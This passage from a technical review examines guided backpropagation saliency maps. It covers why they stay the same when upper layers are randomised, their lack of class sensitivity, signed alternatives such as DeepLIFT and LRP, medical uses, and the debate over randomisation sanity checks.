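The assumption that filters are at right angles to one another is realistic only for some layers. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so at most 27 of them can be at right angles to one another. The first theorem, by contrast, requires many more filters than weights per filter.

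Together, the theorems suggest why randomizing the upper layers barely changes a map. Random layers align signals well, so the signal that leaves them still resembles the activations of the highest trained layer. Randomization doesn't change those activations, so the trained lower layers receive nearly the same signal as before and produce nearly the same map.

### Experiments on alignment

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 with ImageNet validation images, using both random and trained weights. They started with the plain gradient and replaced its rule with a negative filtering rule in more and more layers, from the top down. For guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, the map aligned more closely with the image as they replaced more layers. The alignment was much higher in the random network than in the trained one. The random weight vectors of different units were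 nearly perpendicular and similar in length, as the second theorem requires, while the trained weights departed from both conditions.

Starting the backward pass with a middle layer's own activations gave even better alignment. In the trained network, ordinary guided maps of a bird lacked both its colours and the branches behind it. Starting from a middle layer restored the branches but not the colours. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network loses colour in its lower layers and background in its higher ones.

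Researchers used these maps to study a network's mistakes. In one image, the network mistook a loupe for a tub. As they moved the map's starting layer higher in the network, colour and background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. This can help locate a problem in the network's features, but the starting signal doesn't come from a class score, so the maps can't show how the output layer weighed those features.

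### Where the theories disagree

Zheng and colleagues ran three further experiments to test this theory against its rivals. In the first, they drew the random weights from different distributions. They read Nie and colleagues' theorem as predicting that normal weights give the best alignment, while their own theory predicts that any isotropic distribution does equally well. Weights spread evenly over a ring, which are isotropic but not normal, did as well as normal weights. Weights drawn separately and uniformly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic, did much worse.

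The first result supports the more general theorem, although a theorem that assumes normal weights doesn't imply that other weight distributions must fail. The second is harder to explain by isotropy. For the patch (2, 1), the average of the active filters under the uniform distribution points along (2.75, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the patch. In one layer, the departure from isotropy therefore changes the average's direction very little, and something else in the deep network probably contributes.

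In their second experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the convergence theory of Sixt and colleagues. They read the theory as predicting that no change to the upper weights can alter the map. They set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs, and in convolutional layers, they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content, while random weights left them largely intact.

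This shows that guided maps can respond to changes in the layers above, but it is weak evidence against convergence. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, so about 63 of them remained. In convolutional layers, a position that receives no signal goes dark even if its pattern is fixed. Deleting weights can also produce the columns of zeros that the convergence theorem excludes.

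The third experiment tested a 2023 proposal by Binder, Weber and co-workers that maps survive randomisation because a few large activations dominate the network and remain large. Zheng and colleagues started signals from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two choices gave different alignments in lower layers, but the difference shrank to zero in higher layers, so large activations can't be necessary for the effect.

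### What an untrained network does to the argument

The theory predicts the insensitivity well, but explaining a behaviour doesn't justify it. The first theorem shows that an untrained network also returns the image, and in the experiments it did so more faithfully than a trained one. An untrained network has learned no decision for the map to explain, so a map's likeness to the image is not evidence about what a model has learned.

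The trained network's map loses the branches and the random network's map keeps them, and this difference depends on the trained weights. "Information the model used" can therefore remain a claim about the model if someone compares the map with one from an untrained network. Without that comparison, a viewer can't distinguish what training selected from what any network would return.

The word "used" is still too strong, because a unit can be active and carry information that the output weights ignore or count against the class. Replacing those weights changes the decisions but hardly changes the guided map. In the experiment with large and small activations, two sets of upper units with no members in common produced the same alignment with the image, so the map is unlikely to reveal what either set contributed. It would be more accurate to say that the map shows information that gets through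 the lower layers and is available to the upper ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a map contains enough information for a decision. They rescaled guided maps to the range of the original images and fed them back into a ResNet-18 that was 92.47% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their measure, key information sufficiency, compares the last layer's contributions to the decision for the map and for the original image, and equals 1 if the contributions are identical. The scores formed two groups, and the network was right about the original image more often in the high-scoring group, where the map alone led to a similar decision.

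This is better evidence of use than resemblance, because it measures how the network reacts to the map's content. But a recognisable sketch of an object might produce a similar reaction whichever method produced it. Maps from an untrained network or an edge detector would be a useful control.

The same problem affects their tests with backdoors, hidden behaviors that make a network choose a particular class when a trigger appears in the image. The guided maps highlighted the triggers in backdoored networks, but a trigger that is a visible patch has sharp edges and might stand out in the map of a clean network too.

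### Class information in the difference between maps

Gu and Tresp defend guided backpropagation on class sensitivity, where it looks weakest. A year earlier, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, they and Yinchong Yang had listed it among the methods whose maps do not discriminate between classes. Their defence rests on the faint remainder left when they subtracted one class's normalised map from another's, so the choice of normalisation matters. They divided each colour channel by the sum of its scores. Dividing by the largest score would be simpler, but that score is often an outlier. Using a single sum for all channels could remove a whole colour if the network relied on it more for one class than for the other.

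Suppose the maps for two classes, each with three pixels, are (10, 11, 9) and (20, 18, 22). Their cosine is 0.99, and they would look the same on a screen. Dividing each map by its sum gives (0.33, 0.37, 0.30) and (0.33, 0.30, 0.37). Subtracting the other class's map from each and keeping only the positive values leaves the second pixel for the first class and the third pixel for the second class.

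Maps for different classes can thus be nearly identical and still contain recoverable class information. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports a similarity of 0.99 between maps for different outputs under guided backpropagation, RectGrad and a positive-only form of LRP, compared with 0.59 for the basic LRP rule. In one of Gu and Tresp's examples, an attack tried to make the network misclassify a vulture. When the attack failed, the difference map concentrated on the bird's head. When it succeeded and the network classified the bird as a kite, the map for that class concentrated on the wings.

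Gu and Tresp argue that subtraction explains why one logit is higher than another, which decides the classification. This argument supports their enhanced method more than the ordinary guided map, which users look at on its own.

### Medical images and heart signals

The upper layers matter less when the goal is to locate an abnormality with a local texture or edge. There may be only two classes, healthy and diseased, and the lower layers may already respond to the relevant signs. A map that marks many small regions may be useful when disease spreads through an organ. *A Novel Implementation of Machine Learning for the Efficient, Explainable Diagnosis* (2022) uses guided maps of chest CT scans to trace signs of COVID-19 such as ground-glass opacities, which are hazy areas in the lungs. Grad-CAM showed only general regions.

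A study of eye disease provides firmer evidence. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 saliency methods with lesions that experts had marked pixel by pixel. One task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, which scatters small lesions across the retina. On 81 annotated photographs, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the experts' markings significantly better than all the other methods. Guided backpropagation also did well on a second disease, in which fluid collects in the retina.

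The maps depended on the network as well as the image. Ayhan and colleagues computed them for five networks trained on the same task, and for one photograph, two of the maps highlighted a pale lesion that the other three did not. Training had changed all the layers, so these differences could come from the lower ones. The experts' markings show where the lesions are, but not which ones the network relied on. The study supports guided backpropagation as a way to find lesions, but provides less evidence of its value for explaining a diagnosis.

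Other medical studies disagree about guided backpropagation. *Automatically detecting Crohn’s disease and Ulcerative Colitis from endoscopic imaging* found that its maps were less noisy than plain gradients and had higher values on reddened tissue, but warns that lighting may bias them. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* cites one study in which the method gave consistent maps of fetal hearts in ultrasound and another in which it did worse than other methods on Alzheimer's disease. *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* rejected guided backpropagation because of the randomisation results and chose the gradient and Grad-CAM instead.

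Some papers use the method for purposes that its defence doesn't support. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* gives the original reason for using it, which is its focus on excitatory contributions. But the paper aims to find the brain regions that matter for distinguishing subtypes of Parkinson's disease, and this requires class sensitivity.

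The 2025 study *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* uses a network to locate an extra electrical connection in the heart, choosing among 24 regions. The data are 8,842 simulated recordings based on one person's heart. The relevant signs are short features of the waveform, and the network has only three convolutional blocks, so local features may contribute much to the classification. The journal version of September 2026 states that guided backpropagation does not inherently focus on any one class. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues therefore used Guided Grad-CAM, in which the Grad-CAM map supplies the class information, to compare the importance of the electrocardiogram's 12 leads.

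## Whether restoring negative signals restores sensitivity

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals by design, and critics blame this step for the maps' insensitivity to the class. No theorem establishes whether they are right about trained networks, but the claim can be tested directly by restoring the negative signals, changing nothing else, and checking whether the maps start to depend on the class.

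### Discarded signals and saturation

A small network from Shrikumar and colleagues separates two ways in which a map can miss an input that matters. It has two inputs and one ReLU:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b).$$

The output rises with $a + b$ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1.

At $a = b = 0.3$, the ReLU outputs 0.4 and $y$ is 0.6. The gradient for each input is 1, but the backward signal at the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation gives both inputs a score of zero, as it did in the one-input version of this network. Passing on the negative signal is enough to correct this.

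At $a = b = 1$, the ReLU is inactive, and the plain gradient is zero too. The output has saturated, so setting just one input to zero leaves $y$ at 1, and removing inputs one at a time doesn't reveal their importance either. Restoring negative signals can't help here, because the forward mask blocks the signal.

DeepLIFT gives useful scores at both points because it compares the network with its state on a reference input. If the reference is $a = b = 0$, moving to $a = b = 1$ lowers the ReLU's input by 2 and its output by 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore passes on half of the signal. Each input gets a score of $(-1)\cdot 0.5\cdot(-1) = 0.5$, and the two scores add up to the rise in $y$ from 0 to 1.

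Discarding a negative signal can also give credit to the wrong input. Another network from Shrikumar and colleagues computes the smaller of two inputs as $a - \max(0,\, a - b)$. At $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the output is 1 and only $b$ affects it, so the gradient is (0, 1). Guided backpropagation drops the −1 at the ReLU, keeps the direct path from $a$ and returns (1, 0). It returns the same scores when $a$ is the smaller input, so it always credits $a$.

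Saturation may be rare in practice. On MNIST, Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, which is designed to handle saturation, did about as well as gradient times input.

### Paired rules on VGG-16

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, by Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, compares positive-only methods with counterparts that keep both signs. All its experiments used VGG-16.

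The version of guided backpropagation that keeps negative signals is the plain gradient. The modified RectGrad applies its threshold to the absolute value of signal times activation, so that large negative signals can also pass. The modified LRP uses a rule with a parameter $\gamma$ that gives extra weight to positive contributions. An infinite $\gamma$ gives the positive-only z+ rule, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the basic rule, LRP-0.

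They also altered Grad-CAM to take absolute values before adding up the feature maps, a change they call positive aggregation. This removes the signs without setting anything to zero.

Class sensitivity was measured by computing one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, then taking the rank correlation of their HOG descriptors. The correlations were averaged over the PASCAL VOC 2007 images.

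They also used the pointing game on images that contain objects of several classes. A method scores a hit if the largest value in its map for a class lies on an object of that class. In a restricted version, they computed only the map for the highest-scoring class and checked it against the objects of every class in the image. A method that points to the same object for every class scores the same in both versions, while a method that points to the object of the given class scores lower in the restricted one.

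| Method | Signs | Correlation between maps | Pointing game | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | positive only | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Gradient | both | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| RectGrad | positive only | 0.99 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided RectGrad | both | 0.72 | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| Positive-only LRP | positive only | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| LRP-0 | both | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
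| Grad-CAM, positive aggregation | removed | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM | both | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |

The first pair is the cleanest test, since the two methods differ only in backward rectification. Removing that step lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.44. In the cascading randomisation test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the three positive-only propagation rules were likewise insensitive to the weights, while their counterparts were not. This is strong evidence that zeroing negative signals causes guided backpropagation's near-total insensitivity on VGG-16.

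The other pairs differ in more than one way. Two-sided RectGrad still favours strongly active units, which are the same for every class, and this may explain why its correlation stays at 0.72. LRP-0 amounts to gradient times input, so the image appears in both of its maps. The altered Grad-CAM shows that discarding the signs is harmful even if nothing becomes zero. Its correlation was 0.69 at the last convolutional block and between 0.94 and 0.99 at the earlier blocks.

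Restoring the signs did not make the gradient very class-specific. The gradient's accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points in the restricted game, compared with 1.2 for guided backpropagation and 25.2 for Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues also saw that gradient maps for different classes still looked alike on many images. They note that earlier studies disagree on this point, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

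### The dispute over two-sided RectGrad

Kim and colleagues considered a two-sided threshold when they designed RectGrad, but rejected it. Their example is the function $a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ at the point (3, 2, 1, 0), where the four terms are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, the two-sided rule selects the third, which lowers the output, while the one-sided rule selects the second, which raises it most. In their sample images, applying the two-sided rule below the output layer often highlighted the background or missed the distinctive parts of the object.

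Yet in the pointing game the two-sided rule found the right object more often than the original, in 59.5% of cases compared with 51.2%. A unit that strongly lowers one class's score can help explain why the network scores another class higher, so excluding it can discard useful information.

Kim and colleagues also reported that RectGrad is class-sensitive. They altered images slightly to change the network's prediction, and many of the RectGrad maps changed visibly. The correlation of 0.99 between maps for different classes contradicts this. Altering an image also changes the activations, and RectGrad uses the activations to choose which units pass, so the maps could have changed without any influence from the class. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended threshold, which blocks the lowest 98% of the scores, and RectGrad still failed their tests, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain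 the disagreement.

### How DeepLIFT mixes the signs

DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that passed the tests of Sixt and colleagues. They traced its success to the rule for linear layers, which handles positive and negative changes from the reference separately and then lets them affect each other. For units whose activation lies above the reference, the signal for positive changes is

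$$r^+_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T r^+_l + (W_l^-)^T r^-_l .$$

Here $W_l^+$ contains the positive weights of layer $l$, and $W_l^-$ contains the negative weights, which keep their signs. The signals $r^+$ and $r^-$ are for the positive and negative parts of each unit's change. An input above its reference raises some units in the next layer through positive weights and lowers others through negative weights, so its score must use both signals.

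In an ablation, Sixt and colleagues then removed the mixing by passing the positive signal only through positive weights and the negative signal only through negative weights. The positive signal then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, which their theorem covers. The theorem also covers the negative signal if we take its layers in pairs, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. As predicted, the altered method converged, and it was among the fastest to do so.

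The result suggests that a method needs to combine negative numbers with positive ones, because the ablation still passes negative numbers towards the pixels but keeps them separate from the positive ones. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] kept perpendicular vectors perpendicular in the earlier example, but it loses this property if we keep only its positive entries. The cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then rises to 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95 after one, two and three multiplications.

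Two experiments by Shrikumar and colleagues show the practical effect. In the first, they tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target class from its score for the original class, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule moved the network's output furthest towards the target. This rule averages the effect of the positive and negative changes over both orders of adding them. Guided backpropagation did poorly, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this is because it discards negative gradients. Another possible reason is that they subtracted the scores without first normalising the maps, so a difference in overall brightness could have hidden the faint class information that Gu and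 Tresp later recovered.

The second experiment used artificial DNA sequences containing inserted binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. When the task was to detect GATA1 alone, a sound method should give TAL1 patterns a score near zero, but guided backpropagation times input gave them positive scores. When the task required both proteins, guided backpropagation times input never missed a strong TAL1 pattern, while gradient times input sometimes did.

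### LRP with negative contributions

LRP can restore negative contributions gradually. A rule with two parameters multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the negative shares, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that the total stays the same. The earlier unit with a relevance of 4 had inputs that contributed 6 and −2, and the positive-only rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) assigned them 4 and 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ they get 8 and −4, and with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ they get 20 and −16.

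Having some negative entries is not enough to prevent convergence. Sixt and colleagues found that signals still converge at $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the most common setting. Using $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ weakened convergence on VGG-16, but convergence remained considerable on ResNet-50.

The stronger setting also produced rather noisy maps, and the example suggests why. The absolute values of the scores sum to 12 in the second case and 36 in the third, though the relevance is only 4 in both. Each layer can thus multiply the absolute total by up to three or nine, respectively, and the final map depends on how these large numbers cancel.

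### Repairs near the output

Other fixes keep the positive-only rule in most layers and add a contrast between classes at the top, at the end, or in some of the layers.

Contrastive LRP, from Gu, Yang and Tresp, computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes combined. It then normalises both maps and subtracts the second from the first, much as Gu and Tresp later did with guided maps. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps have already converged by then. Subtraction can reveal class information that remains after the backward pass, but it can't recover what the lower layers have removed.

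Gu, Yang and Tresp attributed the insensitivity to missing forward masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues disagree. Guided backpropagation supports their view, because its maps are insensitive even though it applies the forward mask and, on VGG-16, the switches.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop changes the rule only at the last fully connected layer. It computes the positive shares for the class, computes them again with the sign of every weight reversed, and subtracts the second set from the first. This brings negative signals into the calculation and makes the maps more class-sensitive. But every layer below still uses the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues point out that with more fully connected layers, the maps would again not depend on the class.

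Using signed LRP in the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule in the convolutional layers lets the upper layers scale the map only region by region. On VGG-16, random signals stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align when they reached the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, even the regional control largely disappeared. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to connect most of the positions.

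### What the signs cost

Maps that keep both signs are noisier. Kim and colleagues followed the gradient down through Inception v4 and found that irrelevant regions had small values in the upper layers, but these grew with each multiplication, so some plain backgrounds had high scores in the finished map. RectGrad blocks small values at every layer so they can't build up. Zheng and colleagues say LRP came to treat positive and negative contributions separately because of noise.

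Class sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that a map finds the pixels the network needs. Kim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with remove and retrain, a procedure that replaces the pixels a method ranks highest with a constant value, retrains the network and measures its accuracy. They averaged the results over five fractions of pixels removed. A good ranking should lower the accuracy, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 0.557 for the class-sensitive gradient, no better than the 0.556 for a random ranking, and 0.550 for guided backpropagation. RectGrad had the best result, 0.539, followed by gradient times input with 0.541. Both of these methods multiply by the image.

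### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods put the contrast into the quantity being explained. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a proposal to start the backward pass from a class's probability instead of its logit. With $f_k$ for the logits and $p_k$ for the probabilities, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x} - \sum_s p_s \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x}\Big).$$

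The result is the gradient of the target class minus a weighted average over all classes, so evidence that the classes share cancels. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided class probabilities because these also depend on the other classes' scores, but a contrastive explanation needs this dependence. The review confirms that the method gives a weighted contrast. It also points out that the original paper measures every result by the class probability, which is the quantity the method differentiates. Starting guided backpropagation from the class probability would introduce a contrast only at the top of the network, and every ReLU below would still rectify the signal.

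Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, report both class sensitivity and faithfulness for a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. Their method computes the gradient of the target class at the last convolutional layer, and the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part of the target's gradient along this average. If the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the average is (2, 2), the remainder is (1, −1). The second feature supports the target, but it supports the other three classes more on average, so it now counts against the target. A ReLU removes negative values only at the end.

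A test on ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large compared the top 5% of pixels in each method's maps for the two most probable classes. The median overlap was significantly below one half on all four networks for CASE, but only on DenseNet-201 for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM also keeps its signs until a final ReLU, and Khakzar and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.03 between its maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. The two results are compatible, because those classes have little in common, while the two most probable classes are often similar. Keeping the signs is therefore not always enough to distinguish similar classes. Some overlap between maps may also be correct, since the evidence for two dog breeds lies on the same dog.

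To measure faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and recorded how much the network's confidence fell. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on all four networks. On VGG-19, CASE's average drop of 0.132 was significantly smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and ScoreCAM's 0.147. They also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG-19, but they report a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++ (0.102) than for CASE. They explain the VGG-19 result by suggesting that removing features shared by several classes can lower the network's confidence more than removing the features that distinguish those classes.

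*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) keeps positive and negative signals in two separate streams. It writes each weight matrix as $W = P - N$, where $P$ and $N$ have no negative entries. If we ignore the ReLUs, one step turns the streams $p$ and $n$ into $Pp + Nn$ and $Np + Pn$. This multiplies the difference between the streams by $W$, as in the true network, and their sum by $P + N$.

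This sum has the same weakness as other positive-only signals. For the matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]], $P + N$ is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which sends every vector to a multiple of (1, 1) in one step. Only the difference between the streams keeps the information that distinguishes the signals. Zimmermann and Loho found that the raw streams become very large in deep networks, and they subtract a multiple of the product of absolute weights to control this. A multiplier of 0.5 gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient, and a multiplier of 0 leaves the streams unchanged.

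In one configuration on VGG-16, pointing accuracy was 0.898 at a setting of 0.5 (the gradient alone), 0.956 at 0.35, and 0.401 at 0 (the untreated positive matrices). A random map scored 0.458, so the untreated matrices were useless for finding the object, but keeping a little of their shared pattern was more accurate than using the gradient alone.

*Hidden Monotonicity* also shows that guided backpropagation can score well on faithfulness. One test removes pixels in order of their score and measures how much the class's logit falls. With 20% of the pixels removed on ResNet-18, guided backpropagation scored 1.757, the highest in the main comparison, while the best version of the two-stream method SplitCAM scored 1.395. On VGG-16, SplitCAM scored higher, with 2.404 against 2.302. The ImageNet test images mostly show one kind of object, so a map that marks that object whichever class it is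 meant to explain can still pick out the pixels whose removal lowers the correct class's logit.

*Playing the Network Backward* found a different trade-off for signed LRP rules. On VGG-16, a version tuned for localisation placed 0.685 of its scores on the object, compared with 0.613 for LRP-ε. But LRP-ε did better on a test that removed pixels and tracked the output.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares gradient-based methods with versions of the same methods that have no access to the class. Without class information, the methods differed much less, so part of the advantage of class-specific methods came from knowing the class rather than from how they compute the map. The methods' ranking also changed with the values used to replace removed pixels.

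## Whether the randomisation test proves a failure

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the layer randomisation test. The most modest is that passing is necessary, because a map that explains a trained network must change when random weights replace the trained ones. The second is that passing is sufficient, so a map that changes must be a good explanation. The third is that the similarity score measures faithfulness, meaning how closely a map reflects what the network computes, so methods can be ranked by how much their maps change. Most published objections concern this third conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues presented the test as a minimum requirement, but Hedström and colleagues attribute the third conclusion to them as well.

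### Signs, black pixels and rescaling

The dispute began when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights gave much the same maps as trained ones. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that a network's architecture largely shapes these features. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, replied that two choices in the analysis had created the similarity.

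The randomisation test included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and inflate the rank correlation of absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly excluded them and compared the remaining pixels for 50 images. The correlation then fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, and stayed near 0.4. It stayed above zero because the method multiplies by the image. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, which accounts for all of the remaining correlation.

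The other choice was to take absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. In signed pictures, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers became random.

The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline, and this sum approached zero as the network lost its trained weights. Rescaling hides this change too, because stretching every map to the full range of brightness makes tiny scores look as bright as large ones.

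Adebayo and colleagues responded in their longer paper by reporting rank correlations both with and without absolute values. The signed correlations show that Integrated Gradients does not ignore the weights, but they do not show the same for guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues kept the signs and still found that guided maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Rescaling hides changes in the overall brightness of guided maps, but brightness does not show which pixels mattered.

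### Tasks that make good maps look alike

In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing a saliency map could sensibly mark. Even an untrained network may represent the digit well, so good maps for a trained and an untrained network could both show it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a failed test may then result from the task rather than the saliency method. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where most pictures show one centred object.

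They express this as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The saliency map $S$ depends on the image $X$ and on the model $M$, which is either trained or random. The task $T$, a joint distribution of images and labels, affects both the images and what the trained model learns. The model and the map are therefore also connected by a path that runs from $M$ back to $T$ and through $X$ to $S$. To isolate the effect of the model, Yona and Greenfeld compare the maps within each task and average over the tasks:

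$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T=t \mid X=x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big].$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as recognising digits. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks that could have produced the same image.

They call the task a confounder, which is not quite right, because holding the image fixed already blocks the path through $X$ in their graph. The task matters because it determines what the trained model has learned, and so how much its map should differ from a random model's. Their advice to test on more than one task is still sound.

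For one artificial task, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. They found that on intact digits, this network's guided maps clearly differed from those of a random network. For ordinary digit recognition, they relied on the 2018 finding that guided maps do not change when the network is randomised, a finding Adebayo and colleagues had corrected a year earlier.

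In two other tasks, an image could contain two objects. In the first, each image showed a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In the second, each image paired two small ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label, so with an espresso next to a baboon, the network could ignore the baboon. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the espresso and baboon example, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso after fine-tuning. The maps of a random network, and of the pretrained network before fine-tuning, marked both photographs.

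Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. They also warn that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

The espresso example is good evidence that guided maps depend on training, but it provides little evidence about whether they depend on the upper layers. The random network differs from the trained one in every layer, and fine-tuning can change every layer too. If the lower layers learned to suppress the baboon, the forward mask would remove it from the map regardless of the signal from the upper layers. Testing the upper layers would require keeping the fine-tuned network and either randomising only its output weights or computing the map for a different class.

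The objection is strongest for images with a single object. It largely doesn't apply to photographs that show objects of several classes, because a map for the cat should differ from a map for the dog next to it. Guided maps for different classes are nearly identical even on these photographs.

### A conflict with occlusion tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank the methods differently. Occlusion tests cover the regions that a map scores highest and record how much the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation does poorly when the upper layers are randomised but well in occlusion tests.

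They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. In each image, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one by one, with the same regions from a blurred copy. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, and blurring removed their texture but kept their colours. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

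The two results are compatible, because a map that marks the only object in a photograph does well in an occlusion test whichever class it is meant to explain. The test would reveal the insensitivity only in images with several objects, where some of the map's 30 regions would fall on the wrong object.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also imperfect, since it creates unnatural images and its results depend on what replaces the covered regions. They prefer it because it at least tests the trained network. They doubt that maps from a network with random upper layers matter in practice, since nobody would use such a network.

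### Why noisy maps get good scores

Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict to SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same position in two maps, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = m\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where $m$ compares the average scores of the two patches and equals 1 if they are the same, and $c$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the fraction almost vanishes. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A program that ignored the network and printed new random noise every time would therefore get an excellent result.

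Noise can also hide a pattern that has not changed at all. Suppose that both maps contain the same pattern, plus independent noise whose variance is $q$ times the pattern's variance. With equal means, and ignoring the constant, the formula reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The score is 0.5 when the noise has the same variance as the pattern, and 0.1 when it has nine times the variance. In the second case, the pair of maps would appear to pass the test even though randomisation did not affect their pattern.

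Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps have a similar weakness. Before computing the mean squared difference, they divide each map by the square root of its average squared score. Adebayo and colleagues divided by the largest absolute score, which lets a single extreme pixel change the result. With the new normalisation, the mean squared difference equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity between the maps, so two perpendicular maps have a difference of 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value, which Binder and colleagues take as a sign that noise contributed to the two methods' good results.

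This is a serious objection to ranking methods by their scores, but it does not explain guided backpropagation's result. Independent noise only lowers the similarity between two maps that share a pattern, so it can make an insensitive method look sensitive but cannot make a sensitive one look insensitive. By the formula above, maps with an SSIM of 0.99 can contain noise with at most about 1% of the pattern's variance.

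### What the lower layers preserve

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers change. They write the network as

$$f(x,\theta_R) = g(\phi(x),\theta_R),$$

where $\phi$ contains the untouched lower layers and $\theta_R$ the random weights above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of upper weights can make the output respond to it. Its score should be close to zero both before and after randomisation.

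To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomised the later layers with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish, the features of a face, and a golf ball and flagstick stayed visible, while a lake and a lawn stayed mostly blank. Maps that explained the summed activations of layer 12, without reference to any class, had similar blank areas.

Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. The network still computed much the same function, so a faithful map should have changed little. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection barely changed, and it was stronger than the part that came through the random weights, which did change.

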